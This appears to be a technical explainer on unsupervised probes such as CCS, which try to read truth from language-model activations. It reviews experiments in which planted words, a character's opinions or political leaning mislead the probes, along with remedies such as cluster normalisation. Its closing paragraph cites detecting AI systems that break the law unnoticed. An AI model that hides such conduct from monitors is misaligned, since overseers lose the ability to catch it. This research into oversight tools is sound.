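The remaining check is to train from several random starts and measure how often two runs put an input in the same class, swapping the class names if that improves the match. If the classifiers are undecided between the classes, noise determines their answers, and two runs agree on about half of the inputs. If they put every input in one class, two runs agree on all of them, so high agreement is reassuring only if it exceeds what the class sizes would produce by chance. For example, two unrelated runs that each put 97% of inputs in the same class agree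 on 94% of inputs on average, compared with 52% for a 60/40 split.

### CCS probes with a high loss and good accuracy

In a 2023 analysis, Fabien Roger examined CCS probes on UnifiedQA and GPT-J. He used only datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy. On new questions, some CCS probes had a loss above the 0.2 baseline.

These probes hadn't collapsed. They often called both statements in a pair true, or both false, with too much confidence, but still tended to give the correct statement the higher probability. For example, probabilities of 0.99 for "Yes" and 0.90 for "No" have a CCS loss of 1.60, although the averaged prediction of 0.545 gives the answer "Yes". One such pair in ten raises the average loss to 0.205 even if the other nine each have a loss of 0.05. Roger attributes the high losses to overfitting. A loss above the baseline is therefore a reason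 to distrust a probe's probabilities more than its answers.

Probes with random weights averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easy datasets when each was scored by the more accurate of its two readings. CCS did better, but 50% is still too low a baseline for judging whether training has helped.

Roger also tested whether CCS finds a unique direction. He trained a probe, then trained another whose direction had to be at right angles to the first, and continued until he had 20. Accuracy fell only slightly. On UnifiedQA, with all datasets combined, it went from 92% for the first probe to 91% for the second. But when he removed the direction from the average false statement to the average true one, which takes labels to find, accuracy dropped to about 50%.

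One direction thus contained all the information about truth that a linear probe could use, and each CCS probe picked up part of it. Two directions at right angles can both overlap with a third, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) both overlap with (1, 0). Different random starts usually led CCS to similar directions, but this agreement doesn't rule out other directions that would do as well. It also makes more sense to compare the probes' answers than their directions, since probes at right angles may classify the questions almost identically.

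Another of his tests needs no labels if the researcher only checks whether the answers change. He added the same words, such as "That's right!", to the end of every statement. This made CCS much less accurate on GPT-J's last layer, where a probe trained with labels still worked, but it made no difference on UnifiedQA.

### Any yes–no feature can have a loss of zero

A probe can pass all of these checks and still have nothing to do with truth. Let $h(q)$ be any feature of a question that is either 0 or 1, such as whether a film review mentions the director. Suppose a probe gives the "Yes" statement a probability of $h$ and the "No" statement a probability of $1-h$. Its CCS loss is

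$$\big(h + (1-h) - 1\big)^2 + \min(h,\ 1-h)^2 = 0$$

and its averaged prediction is $h$. This is the whole proof of the first theorem of Farquhar and colleagues. If about half of the reviews mention the director, the classes are balanced, every prediction is certain, and the loss is far below 0.2.

Their second theorem extends this to probes with a loss above 0. For any probe and any desired set of answers, another probe gives those answers and has the same symmetric CCS loss. Wherever the original probe's answer differs from the desired one, the new probe replaces each probability $p$ in the pair with $1 - p$. The loss stays the same because the quantity squared in the consistency loss only changes sign, and the confidence penalty takes the minimum of the same four numbers. The averaged prediction $\tilde p$ becomes $1 - \tilde p$, which reverses the answer unless $\tilde p$ was exactly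 0.5. The loss therefore can't be used to distinguish a probe that tracks truth from one that tracks anything else.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that the theorems show only that such probes exist. Such a probe may not be linear, and training may not find it even if it is. A linear probe can match the director feature on new questions only if the language model represents something like that feature in its activations. Which available feature a probe learns then depends on the model, the prompt and the training method.

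### Planting a word or an opinion

Farquhar and colleagues planted features in the prompts to see what training finds in practice. They used the language models Chinchilla-70B, T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained to follow instructions. They ran CCS, the principal-component method and k-means with 50 random seeds each and reported the results for every seed.

In one experiment, researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. On IMDB film reviews with Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods fell to about 50% accuracy at classifying sentiment. The principal-component method and k-means instead identified which word had been added, with high accuracy. CCS results depended on the random seed, and for a substantial number of seeds CCS identified the word with 100% accuracy. A probe trained with labels still classified sentiment well, so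 the activations still contained that information.

Comparing seeds would have given a warning here, because some CCS runs followed the word and others didn't. Keeping only the run with the lowest loss, as Burns and colleagues did, would hide that disagreement.

The other main experiment used a more plausible distraction. The prompt described a character, Alice, as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and included a randomly chosen opinion from her about the review. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods accurately predicted Alice's opinion but not the review's sentiment. CCS seeds no longer split into two groups, so comparing them would not have revealed this failure.

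The size of the effect depended on the model and the data. Results for T5-11B were similar to those for Chinchilla, but with lower accuracy. The random words affected T5-FLAN-XXL less, and the researchers had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to get a clear effect with that model. On DBpedia, where the task is to identify the topic of a text, the topic was more prominent in Chinchilla's activations than the random word, and the principal-component method and k-means still found the topic.

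In another experiment, Alice gave no opinion on the text being classified. Earlier examples in the prompt explained that she dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong answer when a text is about a company. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer for texts about companies but did relatively well on other topics. The other unsupervised methods mostly stayed accurate.

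Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe in the main Alice experiment may only detect whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the statement, so these experiments don't prove that the probes detect a character's beliefs.

### How a "Banana" probe can be consistent

Some readers objected that the "Banana" result looked impossible. Both statements in a contrast pair end in the same word, so a probe that detects "Banana" gives them the same probability, which makes the consistency loss 1. One of the researchers replied that the probe had learned a combination of the word and the label. The table compares the two explanations.

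| End of the statement | Probe for "Banana" alone | Probe for the combination |
|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 | 1 |
| negative. Banana | 1 | 0 |
| positive. Shed | 0 | 0 |
| negative. Shed | 0 | 1 |
| Consistency loss for each pair | 1 | 0 |

The combination probe has a loss of 0, and its averaged prediction is 1 for every "Banana" prompt and 0 for every "Shed" prompt. The probe for "Banana" alone has an averaged prediction of 0.5 for every prompt, so it wouldn't classify the word. The combination probe is the one in the first theorem, with the added word as the feature $h$.

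This explanation requires the language model to represent the combination along its own direction, because a linear probe can't build it from separate directions for the word and the label. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* cites evidence for this from Sam Marks's tests on LLaMA-2-13B, although a model has no obvious use for such a combination. Linear probes could identify combinations of unrelated features almost perfectly in every case he examined, including one with "banana" and "shed". When he shuffled the model's weights as a control, they couldn't do this for the combination he tested.

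The reply shows how these probes can have low loss, and Marks's results make it plausible. It is less clear why models represent such combinations at all.

### Political leaning in place of factual correctness

The features in those experiments were artificial, so Canavan and colleagues also tested features that occur in ordinary data. They used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and the same prompting and probing methods that they tested on uneven classes.

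Canavan and colleagues started with pairs of solutions to GSM8K maths problems, one correct and one incorrect, and added a feature to a randomly chosen solution in each pair. When the prompt said that a professor had reached the same answer as that solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points when the feature was extra punctuation, and less than 2 when it was a change of tense. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion reduced accuracy more because it is more prominent in the model.

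Another test used LIAR, a set of political statements with two unrelated labels, one for factual correctness and one for political leaning, so no feature had to be added. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's predictions matched the leaning labels better than the correctness labels, as intended. When the prompt asked about factual correctness, nearly every method's predictions still matched the leaning labels better. The exceptions were ensembles that combined many principal components.

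A similar failure occurred on Civil Comments, a set of comments from news sites. The prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, but the answers from every method except bootstrapped prompting matched the toxicity labels about as well as the labels for sexual explicitness, or better. The ensembles that had helped on LIAR didn't help here.

Some of these failures would be visible without labels. If a researcher changes the prompt from asking about political leaning to asking about factual correctness and the answers hardly change, at least one set of answers is probably wrong. This check only works if someone has thought of the alternative feature.

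### Confidence about questions without a right answer

A confidence penalty favors firm predictions on every question, including those with no factual answer. Suppose half of the questions in a CCS training set have no factual answer, and the probe gives both statements in each pair a probability of 0.5. These predictions are appropriate, but they add 0.125 to the average loss. The probe can avoid this added loss by using any consistent rule to give one statement in each pair a probability near 1 and the other a probability near 0.

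To test this problem, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with normative political claims, such as a claim about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. They used Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. A good method would give correct solutions high truth scores, incorrect ones low scores, and political claims scores in between. With $G$ for the maths scores, $P$ for the political scores and $\mu$ for their averages, they measured relative confidence on maths as

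$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(P) + \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

This is the share of the total variance that comes from differences among the maths scores. It approaches 1 when all political scores lie near the average maths score, and is 0.5 when the two sets of scores have the same distribution. The share is close to 0 when a method mainly separates maths from politics. For example, if both variances are 1 and the averages are 3 and −3, the share is 0.05.

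Every unsupervised method scored below 0.6, and so did the methods that learn from labels on an easier task. Yet some of these methods ranked correct maths solutions above incorrect ones with an AUROC of over 0.8. Canavan and colleagues write in their summary that the methods were often at least as confident on the political questions as on maths.

CCS failed because it separated the examples by the dataset they came from, while bootstrapped prompting did well on maths but marked all politically liberal answers as correct. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is unrealistic and that the large difference between the two kinds of text made some methods more likely to separate them.

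Checking relative confidence requires knowing which questions are political, but not their true answers. A researcher could therefore add some unanswerable questions to a real dataset and check whether the method gives them probabilities near 0.5. Passing this check would still be weak evidence about the method's other answers, and a probe that outputs 0.5 for every question would also pass.

### Removing prominent features before training

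The method in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* sorts the contrast pairs into clusters, then centres and rescales the "Yes" and "No" statements within each cluster instead of across the whole dataset. If the clusters match the added words, every "positive. Banana" statement has the same value for the combination of word and label, so subtracting the group's average reduces that value to 0. The signal for truth remains because truth varies among these statements, as some of the reviews are positive and others are negative.

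To avoid removing truth itself, the method clusters the average of each pair's two activations, where the difference between the true and false statements should cancel. The researchers tested this on IMDB reviews with Mistral-7B, using ordinary centring for the test questions. The table gives sentiment accuracy in percent.

| Distraction | CCS | CCS with clusters | Principal component | Principal component with clusters | Probe with labels |
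|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's opinion | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 | 85 |

Clustering recovered much of the accuracy lost to random words, but when the distraction was Alice's opinion, it helped only CCS. The researchers also found weaker effects from such distractions than Farquhar and colleagues had, and on three models they couldn't reproduce the experiment in which Alice avoids the word "company".

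Cluster normalisation didn't make the probes less sensitive to instructions in the prompt. On CommonClaim, a set of true and false statements, CCS was 66% accurate with a plain prompt and 76% accurate when the prompt introduced a careful professor. With cluster normalisation, the figures were 65% and 76%. The researchers say their method can't separate a model's general knowledge from knowledge it simulates for a character.

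Cluster normalisation did not appreciably improve either CCS or the principal-component method when Canavan and colleagues applied it to the maths problems with the professor's opinion. This may be because the professor's answer was a different number for each problem. Random words and a stated "positive" or "negative" appear in the same form in many prompts, so they are more likely to produce clear clusters.

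The method also assumes that a pair's average contains no information about truth, which the researchers list as a limitation. This could fail for film reviews, because both statements in a pair contain the same review. If the clusters separate positive reviews from negative ones, the "positive" statements in each cluster are either all true or all false, and centring removes the truth signal, as it does when all the answers are "Yes".

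Canavan and colleagues tried adding easy labels to CCS and combining many probes. These remedies sometimes helped, but not reliably. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that another possible remedy, stricter consistency requirements, would be enough. They expect capable models to represent the beliefs of many people and groups because this helps predict text, and such beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own knowledge.

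### What a few labels would add

A small number of labels can expose a probe that follows an unrelated feature. Such a probe is right about half the time, so it has about a 0.3% chance of getting at least 17 of 20 labelled questions right or at least 17 wrong. A probe with 95% accuracy gets at least 17 right 98% of the time. The test is weaker if the feature is correlated with truth, as a widely shared human belief would be. The labelled questions must also resemble the ones the probe will be used on.

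Such labels may not exist for the tasks that motivate unsupervised methods. Canavan and colleagues give the example of detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. They warn that a method could do well on standard benchmarks, and people might not notice its weakness in such a case until it fails catastrophically.
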